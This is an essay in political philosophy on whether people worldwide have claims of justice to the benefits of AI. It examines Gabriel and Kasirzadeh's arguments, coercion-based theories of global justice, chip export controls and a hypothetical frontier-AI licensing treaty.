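The first argument, from Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, relies only on human rights to what makes a minimally decent life possible, such as food, shelter, health care and education. International law recognizes many more, including a right to paid holidays. Sometimes a technology is the only way to secure one of these basic rights. If only one drug can stop an epidemic, for example, the needs of the sick override the owner's right to withhold it.

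They admit that AI rarely meets that standard today. They therefore propose a looser one, under which people can have a claim to a technology if it is the best feasible way to meet a need, even if other ways exist in theory. They think technology is often the best feasible way, because cash aid comes with donors' conditions and institutional reform can take decades. For example, mobile phones helped people in poor countries to trade, learn and get health advice without waiting for aid or reform.

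This comparison is a little too favorable to technology. A supplier can attach conditions to AI as easily as a donor can attach them to cash, and the draft American warning to Pax Silica members suggests that a supplier may want to. A diagnostic model is also of little use to a clinic with no electricity or nurse.

Philosophers also disagree about whose duty it is to meet such a claim. Some think human rights bind states first, and that if a state fails, the duty passes to whoever is able to help. Others think rights bind everyone from the start, but leave each person or company some choice about how to help. On both views, a company that controls a vital technology can acquire a duty to supply it when governments don't act.

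The argument's main limit is that it supports no further claims once people's needs are met. Suppose an AI model lets clinics diagnose tuberculosis and earns its owner $1 billion a year. Once every patient can get a diagnosis, nobody has a further claim under this argument, even if the owner's earnings rise to $50 billion. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the standard of a decent life rises with technology, so AI could expand what people have a right to. Even so, their claims would end once they reached that higher standard.

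Nagel could accept most of this argument, which begins from his own remark that everyone owes "some minimal concern" to people threatened with starvation or preventable disease. It mainly adds that companies can have this duty too.

### The right to share in science

International law already contains something close to the Central Claim. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed this wording because they thought poor countries could not develop without access to science. The declaration is not a treaty, but Article 15 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), a treaty in force since 1976, recognizes a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications.

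States hardly opposed this right while drafting it, but they never agreed on exactly what it required. In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interprets "benefits" as including material products such as vaccines and fertilizers as well as knowledge. A government therefore could not comply just by letting people read scientific papers. The committee also discusses AI specifically, which supports the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's suggestion that the right could be a basis for benefit sharing.

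According to the committee, states should share the benefits of science with developing countries, "with due incentives and regulations", especially where other rights depend on them. They should also consider this right when they negotiate treaties and vote in international organizations. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) go further in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, arguing that closing the AI divide is a legal duty of cooperation, not charity. They propose four tests for whether states are meeting this duty: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in technical standards, and whether poorer countries are building their own capacity.

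This is still fairly weak as law. The committee's comments are authoritative interpretations, but they do not bind states in the way the Covenant does. The Covenant lets states realize the right gradually, within the resources they have, and nobody has attached a figure to it. President Carter signed the Covenant in 1977, but the United States has never ratified it, as the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The SNAP Crisis and Socio-Economic Rights* notes. It therefore has no treaty duty under Article 15, although it has nearly three quarters of the AI compute installed since 2022.

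If the right is a moral human right, Americans have duties under it anyway. But a poorer country could not cite the Covenant against the United States in a negotiation, where a legal right would have been most useful.

### Beneficence

The second argument is based on how much good sharing would do, not on need. Act consequentialists think people must always do whatever has the best overall results, so they would say AI developers must spread the benefits as widely as needed to do the most good. Many people find this theory too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also offer a weaker principle: if someone can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, it would be wrong not to. This principle sets no cap on sharing, because there may be more good to do even after everyone's basic needs are met.

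The obvious objection is that AI is expensive. One reply is that the cost should be measured against the gain. If a developer gave up $5 billion in profit and people elsewhere gained $500 billion, the cost would be one percent of the benefit. Richard Miller, a philosopher who has written on duties to the distant poor, thinks the absolute size of a sacrifice matters too, and $5 billion is a large one. The reply also works better for finished models, which are already paid for, than for planned ones, which a developer may never build if it expects to give up the profits.

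Beneficence also may not give anyone a claim. A rich man who never gives to charity may act wrongly, but no particular poor person can say he has kept what was hers. According to the Central Claim, everyone is entitled to benefit, but the argument from beneficence shows at most that developers ought to provide benefits. It may not support benefiting everyone either. Someone trying to do the most good with $5 billion would spend it on the people who would gain most, so a comfortable pensioner in Portugal might get nothing.

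Two more of the five arguments apply familiar ideas to technology. The argument from luck is that birthplace unfairly determines people's chances in life, so those who control powerful technology should use it to make those chances fairer. The argument from institutions is that the world economy already imposes coercive and unjust rules on everyone, so technologists who profit from it should help put this right.

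### Inherited knowledge

The remaining and most distinctive argument is about the shared knowledge that AI developers rely on, including the logic of Leibniz and Boole, decades of publicly funded research and huge amounts of text that other people wrote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this "the global tree of knowledge" and base their argument on both its past and its present.

Their argument from the past is that science is a practice that people sustain over generations for a common purpose. The sociologist Robert Merton called one of its norms communalism, which holds that those who draw on the pool of knowledge should add to it. Publishing is the usual way to do this, but they give two reasons why it may not be enough. Some discoveries are too dangerous to publish, so a developer should share their benefits in another form, such as a safe service. A developer may also support science better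 by spending some of its returns on the health and education of people who could carry it on.

Neither reason quite establishes that everyone has a claim to material benefits. Under the first, providing a service is a substitute for publication, so a developer that could safely publish everything would meet its obligation by publishing. The second supports scholarships and laboratories more directly than payments to every household.

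Nozick rejected the idea that people owe something for benefits they happen to receive. He imagined neighbors who set up a public address system and take turns running it. He thought a man who has enjoyed listening from his window does not have to give up a day when his turn comes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that, unlike this listener, AI developers deliberately collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) makes a similar point about scale and adds that AI companies have collected this knowledge without real consent. It also considers the counterargument that the companies give something back, including new mathematical results.

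The scale of the use shows that developers are not passive, but it doesn't show what they owe. A studio that films a Sherlock Holmes story also profits from a shared resource, and most people think it may keep the profit, since the public domain exists to let anyone use old works. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) uses the same feature of the law to argue that AI built on public knowledge should be open to people who can't pay. It reasons that patents and copyrights expire because knowledge ultimately belongs to the public, and that public libraries lend to rich and poor alike. This argument supports cheap or free access, but not a share of the profits.

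Knowledge also differs from land or fish because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scarce part is the work of curating, documenting and hosting it. Suppose the open archives that a developer uses cost $300 million a year to run, and the developer accounts for a tenth of the use. Its fair contribution to the archives would be $30 million a year, and it would owe the same amount if its profits rose from $1 billion to $100 billion while its use stayed the same.

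The argument from the present does better on this point. People all over the world now contribute to AI as miners, teachers, transport workers, taxpayers and data workers, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that none of them should be shortchanged. Companies already pay wages and taxes, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments are fair. A worker who labeled training data for less than a fair wage would have a claim to money, and a company could not satisfy that claim by publishing a research paper.

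If claims on AI rest on having contributed to it, people who contributed nothing seem to have no claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that this argument alone may not give everyone a claim. They answer that, in practice, nobody can sort out billions of small contributions, so the best policy is to benefit everyone.

If a thousand people use a village well and nobody remembers who dug it, it is sensible to give everyone water, including a baby. If someone then found a list of the diggers, the argument from contribution would no longer support giving water to the baby. She would still need it, but that is the argument from rights again.

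### Common ownership of the earth

One argument for including people who contributed nothing to AI is that they already own some of what it is made from. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the earth in its natural state is the common property of the human race. Catholic social teaching has a related principle, the universal destination of goods, which Pope Leo XIV restates in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that everyone is entitled to an equal share of the value of natural resources, and that those who take more than their share should pay into a global fund.

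Steiner's fund, which would share the value of natural resources equally, covers every living person, including infants and remote islanders. AI hardware uses a lot of natural material, such as copper, cobalt, tin and tantalum, but charging for it would raise little per person. Suppose the raw metals in an AI chip are worth $50 and the chip sells for $30,000. If buyers paid the full $50 into the fund on each of 10 million chips, it would get $500 million, or about six cents for each person alive. Charging for land and for the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions would raise more, but most of a model's value would still come from human work.

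Mathias Risse also believes that humanity owns the earth in common, but he infers only that everyone must be able to meet their basic needs from it. His version therefore limits what each person can claim, much like the argument from human rights.

### Risks and harms

Developers also impose risks on people who have no part in AI, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention, without developing the point, that those people may be owed compensation. One way to calculate it is to charge developers for the expected loss. If a developer's work adds a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would cost a country $20 billion, the developer would owe $20 million a year. Cutting the chance to one in 100,000 would reduce that to $200,000 a year. Because this claim is only against being put at risk without compensation, a developer could meet nearly all of it by improving safety, without sharing any of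 its gains.

A different version of the argument comes closer to the Central Claim. People accept the risks that drivers impose partly because they benefit from roads themselves. Someone who bears the risks of AI and gets nothing from it has no such reason to accept them. Unlike the argument from contribution, this one applies to anyone exposed to the risks, even a newborn. But it doesn't establish how large the benefit must be, and money may be the wrong remedy. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights responds to scientific risk mainly by calling for information and public participation, so that a society can decide whether the risk is acceptable.

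*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) starts with people who have already been harmed and uses Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach. This approach assesses justice by what people are able to do and be, since two people with the same income may be able to do very different things with it. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health and control over one's environment, and holds that a life of dignity requires a threshold level of each.

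Sahebi and Formosa argue that AI puts "downward pressure" on these capabilities among people who may already be near the threshold. Mining for chip materials damages farms and fishing grounds. Workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to make ChatGPT safer. Language models have performed worse in languages such as Javanese, though the tests they cite date from 2023 and cover models that are now several generations old.

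They don't estimate how many people AI has pushed below a threshold, and they acknowledge that the thresholds are hard to set and that mining for phones and fridges causes many of the same harms. One objection is that labeling data gives people an income they would otherwise lack. They reply in part that most of the gains still go to rich countries, so relative inequality could grow. Even if it does, this reply is weak by their own standard, because a widening gap doesn't show that the worker has fallen below a threshold. Their other replies, that AI may later replace these workers and that repetitive tasks may erode their skills, are more relevant.

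Like the argument from human rights, the capabilities account requires nothing further once people can live decently, so in that respect it requires less than the Central Claim. In another respect it requires more. If a company paid a town a yearly AI dividend while its supplier poisoned the town's river, the town would have benefited materially, but Sahebi and Formosa would still count this as an injustice. Their proposals include assessing how AI systems affect capabilities before deployment and setting global standards for data workers' pay and mental health support. They also object that, in practice, a few powerful governments write the rules for AI. The Central Claim doesn't address who has a say in those rules.

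### The developer's claim to a return

The people who build AI have claims too. Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" people have in the scientific work they produce. In *General Comment No. 17* (2005), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights traces this right to the dignity of persons and distinguishes it from most intellectual property entitlements. An engineer who makes a discovery therefore has a human right to some recognition and reward, but this doesn't imply that her employer has a human right to a twenty-year patent.

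Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers deserve a fair return for their effort and investment, and that large contributors may deserve more than small ones. They reject only a right to exclusive benefit. They argue that inventing something does not easily create a duty for everyone else to keep away from it, especially if others helped make it possible. Anyone who shares Nozick's view of property will disagree.

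Few developers want to be the only ones who benefit from their technology. Even the Chamberlens, who kept their obstetric forceps secret, used them to help patients. A company that sells its model worldwide lets its customers benefit, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that sales can be enough to share a technology widely if people can afford the price. They doubt that markets will do this for AI without help, because many countries lack the infrastructure to run AI systems. So the practical disagreement is about how much of the benefit developers may keep, and who should pay to reach people the market does not.

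A fair return for a developer has to account for the risk of failure. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a project with a one-in-four chance of success. It must earn $40 billion if it succeeds just to break even on average. A government that looked only at the successful project might call $30 billion of this excess profit. If it took that money, investors would have no reason to fund the next attempt. If the project earned $100 billion, $60 billion of that would be more than the developer needed to break even. Some of the $60 billion is a reasonable reward for taking the risk, and the rest could go to other people without discouraging investment. The Windfall Clause is meant to apply to this last part, because it takes effect only at extreme profits.

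### What a treaty would have to settle

The Central Claim applies to companies as much as to states. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use "technologists" to mean anyone with the power to decide how people develop, fund or use a technology, including executives, investors and policymakers. A treaty binds only the states that join it, but it could reach companies if each member agreed to tax or regulate its own developers. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights already holds that states must regulate the foreign conduct of companies they control.

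If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right, a company's responsibility grows when governments fail to act, so it could not use the lack of a treaty as an excuse. By the same reasoning, an effective treaty would leave companies with less to do on their own.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that institutions that ignore people's claims to benefit are presumptively unjust, which gives negotiators a test. An agreement under which 38 states shared AI tools only with one another would fail it, unless people elsewhere benefited in some other way. The test is much less helpful for deciding how much people should get. One treaty might provide each person with $5 worth of AI services a year and another $100, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say only that everyone should get "something significant". They think the right amount depends on such things as unmet needs, the size of the gains and what others are already doing.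 They offer no formula for combining these, so governments would have to negotiate one.

They also base the claim on being a person, so, as in Caney's view, it doesn't depend on whether someone's government has signed a treaty. It is a separate question whether states owe one another more once they share an AI institution, or once one controls another's access to chips.

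## Could AI controls and treaties create duties of justice?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think a person's claim on AI's benefits doesn't depend on which institutions she lives under, while on Nagel's view it depends almost entirely on whether she shares a state with the people she makes the claim against. Between these two views, several philosophers think international institutions can create duties of distributive justice that are weaker than those among fellow citizens but go beyond relieving severe need.

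Cohen and Sabel (2006) distinguish two kinds of statism in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("Is there no justice outside the state?"). Strong statists, such as Nagel, hold that there is no justice outside the state. Weak statists hold only that people have no duty of equality outside a state, so a treaty could still give people in different countries claims to fair treatment, or even to money.

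### When cooperation creates claims

Cohen and Sabel's main example is the World Trade Organization (WTO). They argue that it in effect makes rules directly for the citizens of its members, even though governments choose to join. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they write, "Opting out is not a real option". A country must accept all the WTO's rules or lose secure access to world markets. On their view, a farmer who dislikes those rules may therefore have a complaint against more than her own government.

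Suppose the WTO's patent rules add $100 million a year to a country's medicine bill, and leaving the organization would cost its exporters $2 billion. The country will stay even if the patent rules are very unfair, so its membership shows only that staying costs less than leaving.

Cohen and Sabel propose a duty of inclusion, under which rule-makers have to give real weight to the interests of everyone who lives under their rules. They don't infer that the WTO must make its members equally rich. Adopting a trade rule without considering cotton farmers in Mali would violate the duty of inclusion, even if the farmers were far from starving. But rule-makers who took the farmers' interests seriously might satisfy it with a rule that left them poorer than American farmers.

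Andrea Sangiovanni bases duties of justice on reciprocity, meaning a fair return among people who produce something together. Citizens keep a state running by paying taxes and obeying the law, and in return they get security and a stable system of property. He thinks they therefore owe one another an egalitarian division of the benefits. He argues that these duties don't depend on coercion, because citizens would still have them if the state temporarily lost its power to enforce the law. Walton objects that reciprocity does not easily explain what people owe to those who can't contribute, such as some severely disabled people.

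Sangiovanni's principle applies between countries only to the collective goods that international institutions produce. Suppose ten countries run a center for detecting stolen AI models that costs $1 billion a year and prevents $11 billion in losses. If all ten paid equally but two of them got nearly all the protection, the other eight would have a complaint of justice. But the principle would give them no claim on profits that another member's firms earned without the center's help.

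In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Darrell Moellendorf says that an association creates duties of social justice if it is relatively strong, largely nonvoluntary, responsible for a significant part of the background rules of public life, and open to human control. He thinks both the state and the global economy meet all four conditions, but that the state creates a duty of equal citizenship and the global economy only a duty of reciprocity.

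An organization that governs only the most powerful AI models would probably fail Moellendorf's third condition today, because those models shape only a small part of most people's public lives. It might meet the condition later if public services came to depend on these models.

Mathias Risse also thinks duties of justice have more than one source. The review of *On Global Justice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists his five grounds of justice, which include sharing a state, being human and being subject to the global trading system. Each ground has its own principles, and only shared membership in a state calls for economic equality. On a view like his, a new AI institution could add a ground without replacing the others.

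The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that these theories may rely on coercion more than their proponents admit. Moellendorf requires an association to be largely nonvoluntary, and Cohen and Sabel's case against the WTO depends on how much countries would lose by leaving. If nobody needed the WTO to live decently, its unequal benefits might seem much less objectionable.

### Coercion across borders

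Other philosophers share Blake's view that coercion creates duties of justice, but argue that states also coerce people outside their borders. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, points out that states use force on a huge scale to keep foreigners from crossing their borders.

Blake replies that different kinds of coercion need different justifications. Abizadeh therefore asks what could make domestic coercion special. He rules out its effect on people's lives, because migrants sell everything they own and risk death to get past a border. Domestic coercion is governed by law, whereas governments deal with foreigners largely at their own discretion. But if this difference were decisive, a state could avoid duties to foreigners by coercing them lawlessly, which Abizadeh calls perverse. He makes the same objection to Nagel's condition that a state owes duties of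 justice only to people in whose name it acts.

The objection also applies to AI, because Nagel's view would imply a weaker duty to people who are treated worse. On his view, if one government cut off another country's chips by decree, the people affected would have no claim of distributive justice. If both countries belonged to an authority that made the same decision in their citizens' name, with hearings and appeals, those citizens would have such a claim.

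Abizadeh concludes that distributive justice is global in scope. Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, reaches a more moderate position by redefining coercion. She thinks Blake and Nagel define it too narrowly, as a command backed by a threat.

In Valentini's broader sense, which she calls interactional coercion, an agent coerces someone by foreseeably and avoidably placing non-trivial constraints on their freedom, compared with the freedom they would have had without the agent's intervention. A manager who dismisses half of a firm's workers coerces them, while a colleague who eats the last biscuit does not, because the loss is trivial. Coercion isn't always wrong. The manager may have had no other way to save the firm, but she still owes the workers a justification.

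A system of rules can also coerce people when no particular agent does. If the dismissed workers have no unemployment insurance, they may have to accept any job, however bad its terms. The manager did nothing wrong, and the market isn't an agent. Valentini calls this systemic coercion and holds everyone who sustains the system partly responsible for it, just as people who owned no slaves shared responsibility for slavery by complying with its rules.

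Between countries, interactional coercion calls for principles about when one state may interfere with another, while systemic coercion calls for principles of social and economic justice, which limit inequality. Valentini thinks both kinds of coercion exist in the world today.

Her account of systemic coercion has to compare the present rules with a world without them, and she admits that there may be several plausible versions of that world. She thinks this matters less than it seems, because almost any alternative would make some people freer, which is enough to make the present system coercive. Even a democracy counts as coercive if the alternative is a dictatorship, since the dictator would be freer. But if nearly every system meets this test, meeting it shows only that people deserve a justification, not how large a share they should get.

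### A duty to build what is missing

Abizadeh distinguishes between needing institutions to achieve justice and needing them for demands of justice to arise at all. People may need institutions to make their dealings fair even though the demand for fairness comes first, just as a fire is dangerous whether or not there is a brigade to put it out. He thinks Rawls's argument from background justice shows only that we need institutions to achieve justice, so the lack of a global basic structure is no reason to deny that justice is global.

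Ronzoni's main question in *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice* (2009) is whether conditions now require states to create a global structure, rather than whether one already exists. She thinks they may when individuals and states deal with one another against a background that nobody can justify, for example because their bargaining power is too unequal. Her examples include companies that move abroad and tax competition between countries.

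AI developers can move too. Suppose three countries each require safety tests that cost $50 million, and a developer offers to build its next data center in whichever country drops the requirement. All three governments would rather keep the tests, but each drops them for fear that another will do so first. Nobody has broken a rule, yet all three have lost control over something they wanted to regulate. Under Ronzoni's argument, they would have a duty to set a common minimum, but the argument alone would not entitle any of them to a share of the developer's profits.

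The political theorist Saladin Meckled-Garcia objects that a duty needs someone who can carry it out, and no global body can keep the world's distribution fair. Ronzoni and Valentini, in *Global Justice and the Role of the State*, reply that global finance and tax competition have left many states unable to secure justice even for their own citizens, and that his reasoning implausibly implies that those citizens suffer little injustice. They conclude that people must do what they can to create the missing institutions, but leave open whether this duty is specific enough to give anyone a right to have it carried out. It may therefore not be a duty of justice in the strict sense.

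They also explain how limited the resulting claims can be. Members of the eurozone share a currency and its rules, but not a welfare state. On their reading of Blake's argument, Greeks would be entitled to an equal share of the currency's benefits and burdens and equal control over how it is run, but not to a German standard of living. A joint authority over AI chips could create similar claims, limited to chips.

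### Is it enough to end the wrong?

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a simple reply to many of these arguments. If the WTO forces an unsuitable model of development on weak states, it should stop, but it is hard to see why that wrong would also call for a principle of equal distribution.

The reply works for many AI disputes. If an export control unjustifiably stops a hospital from buying chips, the government that imposed it should grant the license. If the delay cost the hospital $3 million, the government might owe it that amount. But the hospital's country doesn't gain a lasting claim on American or Chinese AI profits.

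But the reply assumes that the harmful rule ought to end. Some rules that constrain people should stay in force, such as a limit on who may train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The question is then how to divide the benefits and burdens of keeping the rule, and any answer is already a distributive principle, even if it covers only that rule.

### Four cases

The five features of a state that support the domestic argument about tax can serve as a checklist for international AI rules. The table applies them to the WTO, existing AI export controls, declarations like the one signed in New Delhi, and a treaty that would forbid developing frontier AI without a license. No state has adopted such a treaty, so the last column is hypothetical.

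| Feature | WTO and its patent rules | Export controls on AI chips and models | Voluntary AI declarations | Licensing treaty enforced against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common authority | Partly: common rules and a procedure for disputes | No: one government decides for buyers elsewhere | No | Yes, but only over frontier AI |
| Rules that define ownership | Partly: members must protect patents and software | Only indirectly: they limit who may buy or use | No | Partly: they settle who may build the most powerful models |
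| No real exit | Mostly: leaving is legal but very costly | Often: the rules can follow a firm abroad | No: there is nothing to leave | Yes: a state that left would still face the restrictions |
| Power to revise and enforce | Partly: revision is slow, and enforcement favors the strong | Yes, but buyers have no part in it | No | Yes |
| Action in the name of those bound | Only through governments | No | Only through governments | Disputed, especially for states that never joined |

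World Trade Organization (WTO) members must offer patents that last at least 20 years and must protect software by copyright. These rules affect what an AI developer can earn abroad, because foreign firms can't lawfully copy its code and undercut it. Some of the developer's income therefore depends on rules that WTO members made together, just as a domestic firm's income depends on its country's law. This gives poorer members a reason to ask whether the rules divide the gains fairly. Members have already made some allowance for poverty by letting the least developed countries postpone most of these duties until 2034.

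The WTO is less like a state in how it enforces its rules. A member that wins a dispute may raise tariffs against a member that refuses to comply, which Lowry calls enforcement "from the side". But a small country's tariffs hardly hurt a large economy. The WTO's appeals body also stopped hearing new cases in 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of judges. The WTO resembles a state enough to support Cohen and Sabel's duty of inclusion, but it lacks the power to maintain fair shares over time.

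**American export controls.** Since 2023 exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries, wherever the buyer is located (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). A Chinese firm's subsidiary in another country therefore can't escape the rule by moving. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS 2026) told exporters that the rule still applied, although the bureau had stopped enforcing some later rules.

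The controls also cover people who use chips remotely. A rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants for certain licenses to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The latest American rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese developers had used such centers abroad to run Nvidia chips they couldn't import.

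The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. The rule also constrains data centers in third countries, which may have to choose between American chips and Chinese customers.

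On the narrow definition of coercion, the United States coerces only the exporter, because only the exporter faces a penalty. On Valentini's definition, it also coerces the buyer, because the chipmaker would have made the sale without the rule. A company that never offered its chips for sale would be a different case, because the buyer would have had no access to lose. Valentini's account therefore applies more strongly to governments that block a sale than to firms that keep a technology to themselves.

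As interactional coercion, the American rule has to meet a standard for interference between states. Preventing a foreign army from getting chips may well justify it. The January rule opened some exports to China, such as Nvidia's H200 chip, to case-by-case review, but exporters must certify that there is sufficient supply in the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. That condition is harder to justify to foreigners. Preventing misuse doesn't explain why a Chinese hospital should wait until American customers have enough chips. Security concerns would explain the wait only if security includes keeping an American lead in AI. If the condition is unjustified, the remedy is to remove it, not to give foreigners a share of profits.

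**Chinese export controls.** On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

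Most foreign users would therefore lose little under the draft. Those who would lose most are organizations, such as a hospital with confidential records, that can't send their data to a server in China and want to run a restricted model on their own machines.

The American and Chinese controls may matter more together than separately. A buyer refused by one government can try the other, but if both restrict the same kind of access, the buyer faces a pattern of rules that neither government designed alone. That comes closer to systemic coercion, and on Valentini's view the question would then be about inequality as well as interference. This is an inference from her definitions, and it depends on how many countries lack a third supplier.

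The New Delhi Declaration is voluntary and has none of the five features, since its signatories can ignore its initiatives without penalty. Its mention of a duty to share does not by itself create one. The signatories' later actions could matter more. On Sangiovanni's view, signatories that ran a joint project would owe one another a fair division of the results, even if they had called the project voluntary.

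### Does a stricter treaty create stronger claims?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes institutions that would come much closer to the last column of the table. Governments would assess large training runs in advance and could eventually refuse to approve them. An international agency would check that each country's regulation worked and promote research, access and benefit sharing. A Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, would bar states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips.

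Belfield thinks such a ban could work because few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, while each item on the international control list for nuclear dual-use goods has six to 59 manufacturers. A state that refused to join would struggle to buy the equipment elsewhere. An even stricter treaty would forbid unlicensed development everywhere, and its members would enforce this rule against states that had never signed.

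One could argue that the stricter such a treaty became, the more its members would owe to the people it restricted. A voluntary declaration leaves every country free to develop AI as it likes, whereas a strict licensing system limits who may develop the most valuable models, and nobody can avoid its rules. Such a system would therefore partly determine people's shares of the gains, as property law does inside a country. Those who impose unavoidable rules owe the people under them terms those people could reasonably accept.

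Nagel's reasoning gives the argument some support. *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* reconstructs his view as the claim that an inequality can be unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. The separate choices of thousands of firms may produce a gap that nobody is responsible for. But a body with its own procedures for making and enforcing decisions can be a responsible agent. If a licensing agency approved only American and Chinese developers, the resulting gap would be due to the agency's decisions, not just to the market.

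The claim to a share of frontier profits arises when a treaty lets some people do what it forbids to others. A treaty that banned frontier development for everyone would be very strict, but it would create no such claim because there would be no frontier profits to share.

Suppose licensed developers in two countries earn $100 billion a year under a treaty. Without it, they would have earned $70 billion because they would have had more competitors, and developers in other countries would have earned $8 billion instead of nothing. Compensation for that loss would be $8 billion a year. A principle of fair return for cooperation could also apply to the $30 billion that the licensed developers gain from the restriction, but not to the $70 billion they would have earned anyway. A cosmopolitan might claim part of that $70 billion too, but not because of the treaty.

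The restricted countries also benefit if the treaty makes the world safer, so they couldn't fairly ignore that benefit when asking for a share of the $30 billion. Belfield's agency would at least have a mandate to share benefits, though he presents access to chips mainly as an incentive for joining.

#### States can refuse or withdraw

States' consent to the treaty would not be enough to justify its terms, because it would show only that joining was better than being excluded. Consent is a good defense when a state that refuses ends up no worse off than if the treaty had never existed. But a state that refused to join this treaty would still lose its supply of chips and, under the strictest version, would still face the ban. It would bear the main burden of the treaty without a vote or a share of the benefits.

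The right to withdraw is also of little use to a state that can't make its own chips. It is more useful to China, which makes some of its own, and most useful to the United States. If being able to leave weakens a state's claim to fair terms, the countries with the least influence over the treaty would have the strongest claims.

Nagel would disagree, because he thinks an association stays voluntary even when its members can't realistically leave. That reply doesn't cover a state that never joined. Under the strictest treaty, members would use force or economic pressure against such a state, and Nagel would have to say that they aren't acting in its name. Abizadeh's objection applies fully here, since outsiders would have weaker claims than members precisely because nobody had asked for their agreement.

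#### States are not its authors as citizens are

Citizens of a democracy can vote out the people who write their tax law, but they could influence an AI treaty only through governments, some of which they never elected. Nagel might conclude that the treaty lacks the kind of authority that creates duties of justice.

Walton's example of a tyrant who rules by force alone counts against that conclusion. Walton adds that justice can't depend on people having authorized the power over them, because that would exempt many dictatorships. If enforcing rules is enough, a strictly enforced AI treaty would meet that condition more clearly than the WTO does.

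The lack of authorship still affects what people could claim. A state controls the laws on property, tax, schools and work, so it can make up for unfairness in one by adjusting another. An AI agency would control only one activity. It could offer excluded countries cheaper access, a vote on licenses or part of the fees, but it couldn't ensure that their citizens had fair lives overall. If people object that they had no say in the rules, money alone would not resolve their objection. They would need what Cohen and Sabel call inclusion, such as a seat on the body that grants licenses and a right to hear its reasons.

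#### May anyone enforce it against all states?

Some Kantian philosophers hold that a properly constituted state has a right not to be coerced. On their view, forcing such a state into an international body is unjust, even when the aim is justice. A treaty enforced against all states would then be unjust, and sharing its profits would not make it just.

Ronzoni and Valentini reply that a state's rights must rest on individuals' rights and be consistent with them. A right to endanger people in other countries would fail this test. If an unlicensed model could cause mass deaths abroad, a state could hardly cite its sovereignty as a reason to let someone build it. The reply is less convincing if the danger is speculative, or if the members enforce the rules mostly to protect their own firms. A state that complies for the sake of everyone's safety would have a stronger claim to something in return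 than one that merely lost a commercial contest.

If accountable treaties create duties to share and unilateral controls don't, a government that wants to keep its gains has a reason to prefer unilateral controls. Nagel noticed a similar incentive in explaining why powerful states resist strong international bodies. The incentive disappears if duties depend on how much a rule constrains people, not on whether a treaty or a single government imposes it. In that case, the United States and China would already have to justify their export controls to the people abroad who lose access, and a joint treaty would add the question of how to divide the gains from the restriction.

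## What terms would bargaining alone produce?

A government that denies owing anyone a share of AI's gains may still offer one in exchange for something it wants. Michel Justen calls this strategic benefit sharing in his 2024 post *Sharing the AI Windfall*, which considers how the United States could use it. He supports altruistic sharing too, but the post is about "positive-sum trades", deals that leave every party better off. One precedent he cites is the Marshall Plan, in which American aid helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War and gave the United States stronger allies and new customers.

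### Sharing as a trade

Justen describes how the United States could use such trades to reward states for joining a coalition on safe AI, or to protect its own lead so that American developers could slow down and do more safety work. For example, a rival might accept defensive AI systems in exchange for halting some high-risk development, and Taiwan might get money and protection for securing the supply of chips.

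Leading states don't want to give away their lead. In the podcast interview *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024), Manning points out that distributing chips or models conflicts with many of their other incentives. Justen therefore suggests benefits that would probably leave the American lead intact, such as models one to three generations behind the best, narrow models for health care, or access that the United States can monitor and cut off.

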